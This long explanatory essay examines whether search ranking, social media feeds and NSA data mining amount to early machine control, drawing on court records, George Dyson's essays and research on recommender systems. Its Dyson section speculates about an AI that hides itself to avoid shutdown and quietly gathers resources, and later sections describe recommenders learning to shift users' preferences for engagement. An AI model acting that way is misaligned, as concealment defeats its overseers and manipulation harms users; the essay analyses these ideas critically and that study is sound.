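# Are Search Companies and Secret Government Algorithms an Early Form of Machine Control?

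## The systems in question and what control by machines would mean

Search engines, social networks and intelligence agencies hold far more material than any person could read, and they use software to pick out the small part that somebody will look at. Google does this with web pages, Facebook and X with posts, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) with the messages of people abroad. Some writers describe these systems as an early form of rule by machines. Others say the machines only extend the power of the companies and governments that own them, and still others say this power is smaller than people suppose.

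A *ranking system* is software that scores items such as pages, posts or adverts to determine which ones a person sees first. A *recommender system* is a ranking system that picks items the person did not ask for, as a social media feed does. Engineers build both to maximize some number, called the system's *objective*, such as predicted clicks or minutes watched. *Data mining*, a term used more often for the agencies' work, means searching large stores of records for patterns that single out people or events.

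### One search query

Google begins selecting pages before anyone types a query and before it ranks any results. No central registry of web pages exists, so Google uses programs called crawlers to follow links from page to page and download what they find, according to its guide for website owners. It then analyses the text, images and video on each page and stores what it keeps in an index, a database spread over thousands of computers. Some pages are never indexed, and those pages cannot appear in any result.

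When someone types "bicycle repair shops" into Google, software first works out what the words mean, correcting the spelling and adding synonyms. It then narrows down the pages in stages. Much of what the public knows about these stages comes from an antitrust case in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) heard testimony from Google's engineers before ruling that the company had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. The software retrieves tens of thousands of pages from an index of hundreds of billions. A rough ranking selects several hundred of those for closer scoring, which determines the ten or so that appear on the first page. Google says it uses hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device, so the same words bring up different shops in Paris and in Hong Kong. The company also states that nobody can pay for a higher place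 in these results; it sells the adverts around them separately.

Much of the score comes from what earlier searchers did. One component, Navboost, is in effect a very large table of which pages people clicked after which queries, built from 13 months of Google's user data. Newer components depend less on these stored clicks. RankEmbed, for example, learned from a sample of search logs and quality scores from human raters, according to the later remedies ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). It needed a hundredth of the data that older ranking models used, and it especially improved the answers to rare queries. So a repair shop whose page has drawn clicks for a year benefits from that history, while a shop that opened last week depends more on models that assess the wording of its page.

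Google then records what the searcher does. A log called Glue, which the 2025 ruling calls a "super query log", holds the query, the device's location and type, everything the results page showed, and the searcher's clicks, hovers and time spent. Google also records whether the searcher came back from a page, and how quickly. An internal Google document in the court record gives the reasoning: "If a document gets a positive reaction, we figure it is good." The log becomes training data, so this searcher's clicks very slightly change the order of results for the next person who looks for a bicycle repair shop.

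The shift is tiny for each user but large when added up across all users. Google receives about nine times as many queries a day as all its US rivals combined, and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need more than 17 years to collect as much user data as Google collects in 13 months.

### One feed refresh

A feed has no search query, so the system has to predict what the user wants from what they have done before. The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, draws candidate posts from the accounts a user follows and from the rest of the network. A model derived from Grok, xAI's language model, then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways. X published this description with its code. In a later version, X added adverts and suggestions of accounts to follow as sources of candidates, and listed more of the context used in the predictions, such as the topics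 a user follows and the posts X has already shown them.

Facebook's procedure has the same structure. It starts with every post the user could see, which Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* calls the inventory, and ranks those posts by their predicted value to that user. When the inventory is too big to score in full, a model that needs less computation narrows it first. For the Video tab, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a lightweight model selects about 1,000 videos before other models make their predictions.

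The predictions still have to become one order. X multiplies each predicted response by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

Here each $p$ is the estimated probability of one response and each $w$ is how much that response counts. Real weights rarely become public, but in 2023 Twitter released part of its code, and Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found a set of them in an accompanying file. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that by his reading a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets. The company may well have changed the weights since. The example below uses the 2023 weights with invented probabilities.

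| Response | Weight | Holiday photo | Provocative remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% | 5% |
| Retweet | 1 | 3% | 1% |
| Reply | 27 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0% | 0.2% |
| **Score** | | **0.234** | **0.725** |

The system ranks the remark above the photo, with about three times its score, although this user is six times as likely to like the photo. Staff at the company chose to count replies heavily, perhaps because they wanted conversation, but nobody there chose to favour provocative remarks. That preference appears only when the system combines the weights with the probabilities, which the model learned from data. These figures are made up, so they show only that this can happen, and measurement is needed to find out how often it does.

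People also play a smaller direct part in the calculations. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules from the system. Its staff still have considerable control, since they set the weights, the sources of candidates and the filters, and choose what to train on.

The model learns from records of what the user does next, such as replying, liking or scrolling past. As with search, these records include people's responses to what the system showed them, but not how they would have responded to what it didn't show.

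### One intercepted message

The agencies' systems became publicly known in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. Some described PRISM, the NSA's programme for collecting emails, chats and files from big American internet companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple. The companies denied that the agency had direct access to their servers. Public debate then tended to treat the companies' and agencies' systems as one subject, because an intelligence agency had turned out to be using records that companies kept for their own business. The two kinds of system used the same data, but the PRISM documents did not show the NSA steering anybody's search results.

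PRISM's legal basis was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) describes this provision as underlying many of Snowden's disclosures. It lets US agencies compel American communications and cloud companies to hand over the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners whom the agencies believe to be outside the United States. The agencies don't need a warrant for each target. Instead, the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, which works in secret, approves the scope of collection once a year. According to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year.

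According to The Straits Times' *What is FISA Section 702* (2026), the provision bars agencies from targeting US citizens anywhere, anyone inside the United States, or a foreigner as an indirect way to reach an American. But agencies also store the messages that Americans send to targets, and they may search for an American's stored messages without a warrant. Congress let the provision lapse in June 2026 while it argued over these searches, but collection continues under existing court orders until March 17, 2027.

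In an invented case, an analyst suspects a man abroad of buying parts for a missile programme, and the man emails a cousin in Ohio. The analyst enters the man's email address as a target, along with the grounds for thinking that he is a foreigner, that he is abroad and that his messages contain foreign intelligence. His email provider must then turn over his messages. WBAA reports that a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. The email to Ohio goes into a government database with its *metadata*, the facts about who wrote to whom and when. The metadata can be useful even if nobody opens the message.

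The email is now one item in an enormous collection, and software starts to matter. An analyst might run a broad query, say for a type of valve, and then narrow the results by date, language or correspondent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critic's account, describes filter tools that narrow a broad query to particular people, including Americans. The 2026 dispute is partly about whether each use of such a filter counts as a query. An analyst can also start by searching for the cousin by name.

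Public accounts of Section 702 mostly cover only collection and searching, so the scoring step can be described only in general terms. A data-mining program could compare each correspondent's pattern of contacts with those of known buyers, score each correspondent, and send an alert when a score passes a threshold. The cousin might pass it merely by writing often to a suspect. He would then be a *false positive*, a person the system flags wrongly.

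In the last step, the analyst reads the email and decides whether to drop the matter, write a report, inform the FBI, or enter the address of a new foreign contact as a target, which starts the chain again. The cousin cannot become a target under Section 702.

In both chains, software narrows a large amount of material to a smaller selection. The feed's final result is the order of items on the screen, which no employee looks at before the user does. In the agency's chain, the software selects what the analyst sees, and a person acts on that selection.

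### Three meanings of "machine control"

People who say that machines are in control may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In *automation*, a machine carries out a policy that people set and can change. With a speed camera, for example, the authorities set the limit, the camera measures the cars' speed, and fines go out without anyone considering the individual driver. The authorities can still change the limit or remove the camera, even though drivers may feel that a machine rules them. An unjust or secret policy is still automation, and complaints about it should be directed at whoever set it.

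The case is different when a machine pursues a target in ways that nobody chose. A navigation app set to minimise travel time sends lorries down a village lane, past a school. Its designers never thought about the lane. The provocative remark in the example above reached the top of the feed in the same way. In both cases a person set the objective but could not have predicted from it what the system would do. The designers can still close the lane to lorries in the software, and X can change a weight, provided that somebody notices the effect and wants it gone.

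Under *autonomous control*, a machine's outputs settle what happens to people, and no person or institution can in practice correct it. Everyday life has only weak versions of this. One would be a firm that runs its payroll on an old program whose programmers have all retired. The program gets some pensions wrong, no one on the staff can find out why, and the firm cannot switch it off because then nobody would get paid. With enough money and time, the firm could still replace it. Under full autonomous control, people could not correct or replace the system, whether because they no longer understood it, because they depended on it too heavily, or because it resisted the change.

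The words "in practice" matter in that definition because some people have more power than others to change a system. Google's managers can alter its ranking whenever they like, but a shopkeeper whose site has dropped to the fifth page of results cannot. His obstacle is a company that will not change the ranking for him, although to him the system may look impossible to correct.

### Four questions on which the views part

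Some of the disagreement is about who can see how these systems work. Outsiders learned how Navboost works from court testimony, and they learned of PRISM from documents a contractor leaked. It matters whether those disclosures were luck or signs that oversight works, and whether an inspector with full access to a system could understand it.

Another question is how much the systems change what people do. If most searchers click on a result near the top, they may be responding to its position, or the ranking may have put what they already wanted there. Even if ranking does change what people click on, that doesn't show that it changes how they vote or what they believe.

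The systems also differ in who makes the decision. No person approves an individual feed, while an analyst does read the intercepted email. But if the analyst sees only what a filter lets through and nearly always accepts the alerts, they have perhaps handed over more of the decision than the procedure suggests.

Finally, the views differ on whether the present situation will lead to something worse, even among people who agree that today's systems are automation with some side effects that nobody chose. Some expect each task handed to a machine to make the next harder to take back, while others expect companies and governments to keep control because it is so valuable to them.

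## The view that machine rule has begun with Google and the NSA

In essays published since 2005 on Edge, a science and technology website, the historian of computing George Dyson has argued that something like machine rule began with search engines and mass surveillance. His claim grew stronger over the years. In 2005 he wondered whether an artificial mind might be forming at Google. In 2013 he used a theorem of Alan Turing's to argue that a state that polices ideas by machine will suppress original ones. By 2019 he thought nobody controlled the largest systems any more.

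### A visit to Google

Some of Google's engineers invited Dyson to the company in October 2005, sixty years after the mathematician John von Neumann began seeking money to build a digital computer. Google was scanning books in bulk, and one of his hosts explained, "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." Dyson then wrote an essay, *Turing's Cathedral* (2005), comparing the place to a medieval cathedral under construction, where everyone was carving a stone and no architect was visible.

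Much of the essay is about how computers find things. In von Neumann's design, each instruction names an exact location in memory, and one wrong digit can stop the program. Living cells work more loosely, since a molecule acts on the next matching molecule that comes along, wherever it is. Dyson thought a search engine gave computers something like the cell's method, because it finds a page by its content. So far people had used search engines only to look things up. He predicted that programs would start to use them too, and would act on what they found without a programmer telling them where to look.

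Dyson ended the essay by asking what signs a true AI would give of its existence. He thought it would not announce itself, because people might then shut it down. It might accumulate wealth, data and computing power, or secure its own electricity supply, and the people around it would be cheerful and well fed. But a prosperous technology company would show most of these signs with or without a true AI, and Dyson called the idea untestable for now. The essay is therefore no evidence that machines had begun to rule in 2005. It does describe the kind of rule he means, a takeover so gentle and useful that hardly anyone would object. He also left open who would benefit. His earlier piece *The Gödel-to-Google Net* had described people as the synapses of a vast network and asked whether the resulting mind belonged to them or to something else.

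### The argument of 2013

The Snowden documents gave Dyson a second example. In *NSA: The Decision Problem* (2013), which first appeared in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, he treated Google and the NSA as doing the same kind of work. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Search engines and communications records link people to words, ideas and other people. With enough of these links, a machine can make a reasonable guess at what someone is thinking, and one person never knows more than that about another.
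2. A state that can guess what a suspect thinks now can soon guess what he will think next, and can act on the guess. Dyson saw drone strikes on suspects as a primitive first step, and expected governments to move on to eliminating dangerous ideas themselves.
3. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell in advance what every program will do. The only way to find out is to run the program.
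4. In the same way, nobody can always separate dangerous ideas from good ideas that look suspicious without trying them out.
5. A system with absolute power to protect itself against dangerous ideas will therefore also act against original ones. Dyson called this the fatal flaw in the ideal of a security state.

The government described its own conduct very differently. A week before the essay appeared, Robert Litt, general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, gave a speech recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Privacy, Technology and National Security* (2013). Litt accepted that people have reason to worry more about the government than about a phone company, since the government can prosecute and imprison them. He said that controls on what agencies may do with the data they hold protect people, and he denied that agencies used it to repress anyone for their beliefs. A denial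 by the agencies' own lawyer is weak evidence, but Dyson's second step describes what a state could do, and he gave no example of an agency suppressing an idea.

Dyson was also alarmed by one of the NSA's defences, that machines rather than people viewed the data, so legally nobody had read it. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, made a similar statement in *DNI James Clapper Interview with Andrea Mitchell*, a June 2013 transcript from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. He compared the world's communications to a library and said that to him "collection" meant taking a book off the shelf, opening it and reading it, so archiving telephone numbers didn't count. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replied that a book joins a library's collection when the library adds it.

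Dyson thought the defence showed that society was deciding whether human or machine intelligence would have the upper hand. But Clapper described automation under human direction. He said that a computer did most of the work, which was "not being done directly through human eyes and ears", but that humans directed the computer. His definition of collection still matters, because rules that covered only human reading would not restrict what the software selected. A man who emailed a suspect could come under suspicion before anything that counted as reading had happened.

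Dyson wanted the NSA to keep mining data, but openly, much as British police use visible security cameras under public rules. He thought reasonable people might support a buffer of stored internet traffic for law enforcement if an open court controlled access to it. His precedent was Corona, a secret American satellite programme that photographed the Soviet Union from 1960. Its expertise helped build Silicon Valley, and now anyone can see satellite pictures on Google Earth. In *Three Additional Points* (2013), Dyson added that Corona had calmed the arms race by revealing fewer Soviet missiles than Americans feared. He thought reading the world's email might likewise reveal few terrorists, though the public would learn this only if the agencies were willing to say so.

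Clapper objected that openness teaches adversaries how to avoid being caught. Dyson answered that the most worrying adversaries already suspect that someone is watching them. But his remedy is in tension with his larger claim. It relies on citizens and courts being able to change what the machines do once they know about it, and if they can, machines don't yet rule.

### What Turing proved

To see how Turing's result works, suppose a firm sells a program called Checker. The buyer gives it the text of any program and the input that program will receive, and Checker predicts whether the program will ever print the digit 0. The firm claims that Checker is never wrong.

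A programmer then writes another program, Contrary, which contains Checker and takes a program's text as input. Contrary uses Checker to find out whether that program would print a 0 if given its own text. If it would, Contrary stops without printing anything; otherwise, Contrary prints a 0.

The programmer feeds Contrary its own text. Contrary prints a 0 exactly when Checker predicts that it won't, so Checker is wrong either way. The same trick works against any such product, which means no program can make this prediction correctly for every program.

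*Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives this proof and explains that Turing took a longer route. He first showed that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will keep producing digits forever, and derived the result about printing from that. He then tied printing to logic, in effect by matching each program with a formula that is provable exactly when the program prints a 0. A general method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore also predict printing, so no such method can exist. This settled the "decision problem" of Dyson's title, which the mathematician David Hilbert had posed. Later writers introduced the more famous version, about whether a program ever halts. Dyson moves quickly from proofs to programs, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because Turing had connected the two.

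### From programs to ideas

The closest practical case comes from computer security. Fred Cohen, who pioneered the formal study of computer viruses, showed in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that no program can examine code and identify every virus without also flagging harmless programs. Someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other files only if the detector classifies it as safe, so either classification would be wrong.

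Dyson goes further and says that no firewall that admits anything new can keep out everything dangerous, which is false for programs. David Evans, a computer scientist, notes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a program without backward jumps (instructions to return to an earlier line) always finishes. If the danger is a program that runs forever, a filter that admits only programs without backward jumps keeps out every dangerous program and still lets in any number of new ones. But it also rejects many harmless programs, because useful software often repeats steps.

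Even a cleverer filter would have to keep out some harmless programs in order to keep out all the dangerous ones. A filter that admitted every program that finishes and refused every program that doesn't would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This theorem about programs is very close to Dyson's conclusion about ideas.

But the step from programs to ideas is an analogy, and Turing's proof doesn't carry over. A program has an exact text and exact behaviour, whereas nobody has an exact definition of a dangerous idea. Even with software, Evans finds it hard to define what is malicious: a program that replaces the adverts on web pages may be malware, or it may be an ad blocker that the owner wanted. In 2005, Dyson himself distinguished problems that people can state exactly but no procedure can solve from questions that people cannot put to a computer in unambiguous language, such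 as what makes a drawing look like a cat. Turing's theorem is about the exactly stated problems, and "Is this idea dangerous?" is much more like the question about the cat.

Even if the proof did carry over, it wouldn't show how often a detector errs, because it needs only one program on which the detector fails. Evans points out that a detector could still be right nearly all the time, which is why people buy virus scanners even though every scanner makes mistakes. An imperfect detector can also do a lot of damage. A government that doesn't mind punishing harmless people could use a poor one for years, and Dyson himself says that a reasonable guess is good enough. So what he calls a fatal flaw in the security state may harm only the people the state wrongly suspects.

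Trying ideas out wouldn't settle the matter either. If a program eventually finishes, running it will show that. But a program still running after a million steps might stop at the next one or never stop, so the test may never give an answer. If ideas were like programs in this respect, letting one spread might show that it was dangerous but could never show that it was safe.

The way people build detectors is a better reason to expect original ideas to suffer. Since exact detection was impossible, Cohen suggested accepting false alarms and reporting events that are rare in normal use. Original ideas are also rare, so a system that treats rarity as a warning sign will flag inventors and eccentrics more often than people who write what everyone else writes. Where there are very few real plotters, most of the people it flags will be innocent.

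This depends on the detector's design. A detector could look only for known patterns, as Cohen did when he showed how to catch one virus by its first line. It would leave most original ideas alone, but an attacker could get past it by changing a digit. Both designs make errors, and the system's builders decide which errors to risk and where to set the threshold.

In *NSA and the problem of distinguishing good ideas from bad ones*, a post on Scientific American's former blog network, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar responded sympathetically to Dyson. He warned that surveillance would produce a flood of false positives and was as likely to catch good ideas as bad ones. Nothing in Turing's work supports the claim that the two are equally likely. Jogalekar's other argument is stronger and doesn't depend on a theorem. He observes that governments and companies have tried for centuries to suppress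 ideas they thought dangerous, but a censor can at least read a book before judging it. An agency that judges people from snippets, search terms and indirect connections has much less to go on. How serious this problem is depends on the quality of the data, which people can measure.

### From reading thoughts to controlling them

Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and culture, replied to Dyson within days. In *Carr Responds to Dyson* (2013), he read Dyson as arguing that a secretive government that can automate the deciphering of thoughts is on a path that leads "logically though not inevitably" to automating the work of controlling them. Drone strikes were one crude means of control, and Carr could imagine subtler ones that would nudge people away from ideas the government found suspicious.

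He began with a case from 2006, when the internet company AOL released three months of searches by more than half a million members. AOL had replaced every name with a number. Reporters from the *New York Times* identified one woman from her search terms within a few hours, and when they showed her the log, she said it was "my whole personal life".

The case shows how much a search log can reveal. It is weaker support for Carr's remark that "we are our metadata", because search terms are content rather than metadata, and a list of phone calls would have told the reporters less. It is also not evidence of control, since nobody in the story changed what the woman thought. Doing that would require a way to influence her in addition to information about her.

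Carr also noted that the agencies relied on infrastructure that internet companies had built to monitor their customers, and he wanted Dyson's demand for openness to cover Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple too. Google and Facebook choose what people see, which the NSA did not do under PRISM, so if reading people's thoughts does lead to steering them, the companies are better placed to do it than the agency.

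### "No one is at the controls"

By the time he wrote *Childhood's End* (2019), Dyson had turned his attention to the companies. He wrote that programmers once controlled the machines because they wrote the instructions. In his account, machines then began supplying instructions to other machines, a few people grew extremely rich, and it became hard to find anyone in control.

Dyson argued that the companies' models had become the things they were meant to describe. A company might begin by mapping road traffic, but once enough drivers follow the map, it helps produce the traffic it displays. He thought that social networks had likewise become people's connections rather than a model of them, and that the search engine had become human knowledge and begun to control human thought.

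Dyson explained this with analogue computing. A digital computer follows coded instructions step by step. An analogue computer works on continuous quantities such as voltages, and its behaviour depends on how its parts are connected. Dyson thought the large networks behaved like analogue computers even though they were made of digital ones, so no programmer's code determined the overall result. He gave economies as an older example, in which information moved only as fast as gold and silver for most of history.

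This is partly right, since Google's results influence the clicks that shape its later results. But a model that had become its subject could no longer be wrong about it, and a traffic map can still show a clear road where a tree has just fallen. The claim fits social networks better, because a company's record of who follows whom determines whose posts can appear as posts from followed accounts, though it doesn't determine who is friends with whom. Search also depends on people to write what it finds. Dyson had made a similar point in *The Universal Library* (2005), where he imagined a library of every possible book. It would contain every truth among countless falsehoods, and readers would still need authors to find the meaningful books.

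The essay is less consistent about who rules. Dyson writes that no one is at the controls, but also that "new gatekeepers" rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. If they do, people hold the power, which was the mathematician Norbert Wiener's answer in 1950 to the fear of a governing machine.

Dyson's comparison with economies may reconcile the two statements. A central bank can raise interest rates whenever it likes, but it cannot choose what the whole economy does next. Perhaps the companies' managers can likewise change their systems but have little control over the outcome. To establish that, Dyson would need cases in which a system did something its owners didn't want and they tried and failed to correct it, but *Childhood's End* contains none.

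## The view that ranking algorithms already steer people toward their own targets

Dyson wrote that the search engine had begun to control human thought, but he did not explain how software could do this without being programmed to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and lead author of a widely used AI textbook, proposed a mechanism in *Human Compatible* (2019) that doesn't require an artificial mind. A company only has to reward a recommender system for clicks and let it learn from what users do.

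### Changing the user to get the click

Russell argued that a system designed to maximise clicks does better by changing its users than by finding things they already like, because it can keep a predictable person supplied with items they will click on. He thought people with extreme political views were more predictable, so such a system would tend to push its users toward the extremes. The consequences he listed included the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

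The system would not need intentions or any idea of what fascism is to do this. People would have set its target without choosing how it reached that target, as with the navigation app that sends lorries past a school.

In 2020 Quanta Magazine presented YouTube as the most alarming case. One researcher said that after she watched Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube suggested white supremacist rants. She also found that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Her account doesn't cover how these suggestions affected viewers. A system that had only learned that many joggers enjoy ultramarathon videos would make the same suggestion, and the jogger's habits might not change.

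### Ten showings

Whether a real system would change its users depends partly on what its makers train it to predict. Suppose a user starts in state A, where they click on item X with probability 0.5 and on item Y with probability 0.4. Each time the system shows Y, the user has a 0.5 chance of moving permanently to state B, where they click on anything with probability 0.9. State B could be belief in a conspiracy theory or a new passion for gardening. The system shows the user an item ten times.

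A system that maximises the next click shows X every time and expects 5.0 clicks. The user never leaves state A. A system that plans ahead shows Y. The chance that the user is still in state A halves with each showing, and a showing of Y in state A brings in 0.5 fewer clicks than one in state B, so the expected total is

$$10\times 0.9-0.5\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{512}\right)\approx 9-1=8.0$$

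| Showings so far | Clicks expected from X | Clicks expected from Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.53 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.00 |

Showing Y costs a tenth of a click at first and is already ahead after the second showing.

A system can learn to "plan ahead" from ordinary records. Suppose the company normally shows X, except that a small random group of users sees Y first and X afterwards. That group will average 6.7 clicks over the ten showings. If engineers train a model on these records to predict the next click, it will predict 0.5 for X and 0.4 for Y, and rank X first. If they train it to predict total clicks over ten showings, it will predict 5.0 for X and 6.7 for Y, and rank Y first. Neither model contains any description of the user's mind. The second model's prediction would be the same whether Y changed people or introduced them to something they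 would always have liked.

Engineers often use *reinforcement learning* to maximize such longer-term totals. The system learns from the results of its actions which ones bring the most reward over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight than immediate ones.

The example assumes that state B exists and that recommendations can move people there, both of which Russell would have to show about real people. If each showing of Y had a 1% chance of changing the user, Y would be worth showing only with at least 27 showings left. A heavy user of a feed may scroll past that many items in one sitting. So a weak effect doesn't remove the incentive, although it is harder for a system to learn.

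### Experiments on simulated users

Researchers have mostly tested the argument on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences and it would be unethical to polarise people on purpose. The results below come from these simulations.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans (2021) named this problem "user tampering" and defined it. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the photos. Their records in the system are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Her hidden interests therefore affect the system's future reward, and if recommendations can change those interests, the system can increase its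 reward by changing them.

They define a system as exploiting *user tampering* if it makes a recommendation it would not have made had it learned in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone's interests. The planner in the ten-showing example does this, since it would show X if Y had no effect on the user.

In their simulation, a recommender offered each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers built in a rule that an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action.

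The recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. Then it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrists mostly got the centrist articles they already preferred, since the built-in rule gave the recommender no useful way to influence them.

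The polarising rule draws on studies of real social media users, but Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their version as greatly simplified. They also tried a cruder program, which recommended at random for a third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best, and it earned about as much reward. They found it worrying that training repeatedly settled on the manipulative strategy when a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company in this position would lose little by choosing the mostly harmless strategy.

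In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, asked whether a company could predict such changes before releasing a new system. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it to forecast how those users' tastes would change under a different recommender. For comparison, they worked out how tastes would change if items were shown at random, which they treated as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

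The researchers designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes chose less erratically and were therefore more profitable to serve. A far-sighted recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, moved most users into one small region of taste and scored 7.49 for engagement. A short-sighted recommender moved users the same way, though less strongly, and scored 5.71. The researchers then rescored the chosen items by the tastes users had started with. The short-sighted recommender scored 1.99 and the far-sighted one −0.08, which means the far-sighted one gave users nothing of value by their original tastes.

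Adding a penalty for such shifts raised the far-sighted system's score on the original tastes to 6.21. Its engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, which is lower than even the short-sighted system's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

Such a penalty also requires somebody to decide which changes are unwelcome, since people change their tastes all the time and are often glad they did. Russell generally proposes building machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. But such a machine could still gain by changing that behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine, Russell answers that machines could also learn people's "meta-preferences", or their views about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable.

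### Users who try to train the feed

Users can also try to steer the system by ignoring things they want to see less of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out mathematically when this succeeds. In the model, a user decides deliberately whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. The system maximises the time they spend.

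Shirali gives the example of a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose the singer keeps them listening for 60 minutes on average and calm music for 30. The system will keep offering the singer unless the listener refuses more than half the time. Each refusal means giving up some pleasure now for a later benefit. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead will find the effort worthwhile, and that the others end up serving the system's objective. A "not this" button that took a little effort to press would greatly reduce the foresight users need.

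In this model, the listener wants calm music throughout, so a feed can lead people away from what they want without changing their preferences. *Human Compatible* is about the case where the feed does change preferences, which people may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting, and finds conditions under which this suits them better even though they consume less. Both results are theoretical, and people who don't notice the drift won't think to resist it.

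### Do deployed systems plan ahead?

X's published feed formula adds up predictions of how a user will respond to a post, so it is short-sighted in the sense of the ten-showing example. But other companies have worked for years on methods that credit a recommendation with what happens afterwards.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes an early live test on YouTube. The existing system ranked videos by the immediate engagement it expected, and the experimental one by the total it expected over a set number of days. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a similar method on a short-video platform. The method's reward combined viewing time with likes, shares and comments, and the engineers weighted each by its relationship to the user's future time in the app, so "satisfaction"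 in practice meant whatever was associated with people staying longer.

YouTube has since moved beyond tests. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a reinforcement learning system that the company launched first on the page where people watch videos and then on its home page and Shorts, its short-video service. In simplified form, it scores each video like this:

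$$\text{score}=\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}}+p_{\text{leave}}}\times\left(R_{\text{click}}-R_{\text{leave}}\right)$$

The two $p$ terms are the chances that a user who considers the video will click on it or give up on the list. $R_{\text{click}}$ is the total satisfaction the system predicts from then on if the user clicks, and $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the total if they give up. $R_{\text{leave}}$ isn't zero, because someone who leaves one page may return through another. When the engineers set it to zero in an experiment, the watch page's contribution rose by 0.2%, but the main measure for YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46%.

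This system plans ahead in the sense that matters for Russell's argument, but not very far. It trains continuously on the past few days of user records, so it would miss any benefit that took months to appear. It also occasionally puts a random video at the top, much as the company in the ten-showing example showed Y to a random group. If a video changed people's tastes within days in a way that left them more satisfied with YouTube, the system could learn to favour it.

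Ranking videos by satisfaction instead of clicks should help with videos that people watch and regret. It helps less when the ranking has changed what people like, because they will be satisfied when they get it.

Engineers at Pinterest, where people browse and save pictures called pins, wanted users to keep coming back, but return visits are infrequent and hard to trace to any one pin. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes their search for earlier signs that someone would start visiting more often. Among people who used the site at most one day a week, about 4% went on to use it at least three days a week for two weeks. Saving pins and exploring related ones in depth tended to precede this change, but light browsing across many topics did not, once the engineers allowed for how much each person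 had seen.

Pinterest then trained its ranking models to predict such behaviour later in the session, and added those predictions to the score. It now does this on its home feed, related pins, search and notifications. The models learn from recorded sessions, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning, and engineers separately tune how much weight the predictions get in the score. But a pin can now rank higher because of what people do after opening it. The gains were small. One version produced 0.36% more sessions in which users did something substantial, and about 0.1% more weekly users.

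Pinterest openly intended one of its changes to widen people's interests. Engineers doubled the training weight of examples in which a user engaged with a pin unlike those they usually looked at, and the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Staff chose this influence themselves. The change also runs against Russell's prediction, since a company seeking long-term loyalty found it worthwhile to broaden people's interests. Wang and colleagues blame short-sighted ranking for making feeds more uniform, and *RecoMind* (2025), which proposes reinforcement learning for whole sessions, does the same.

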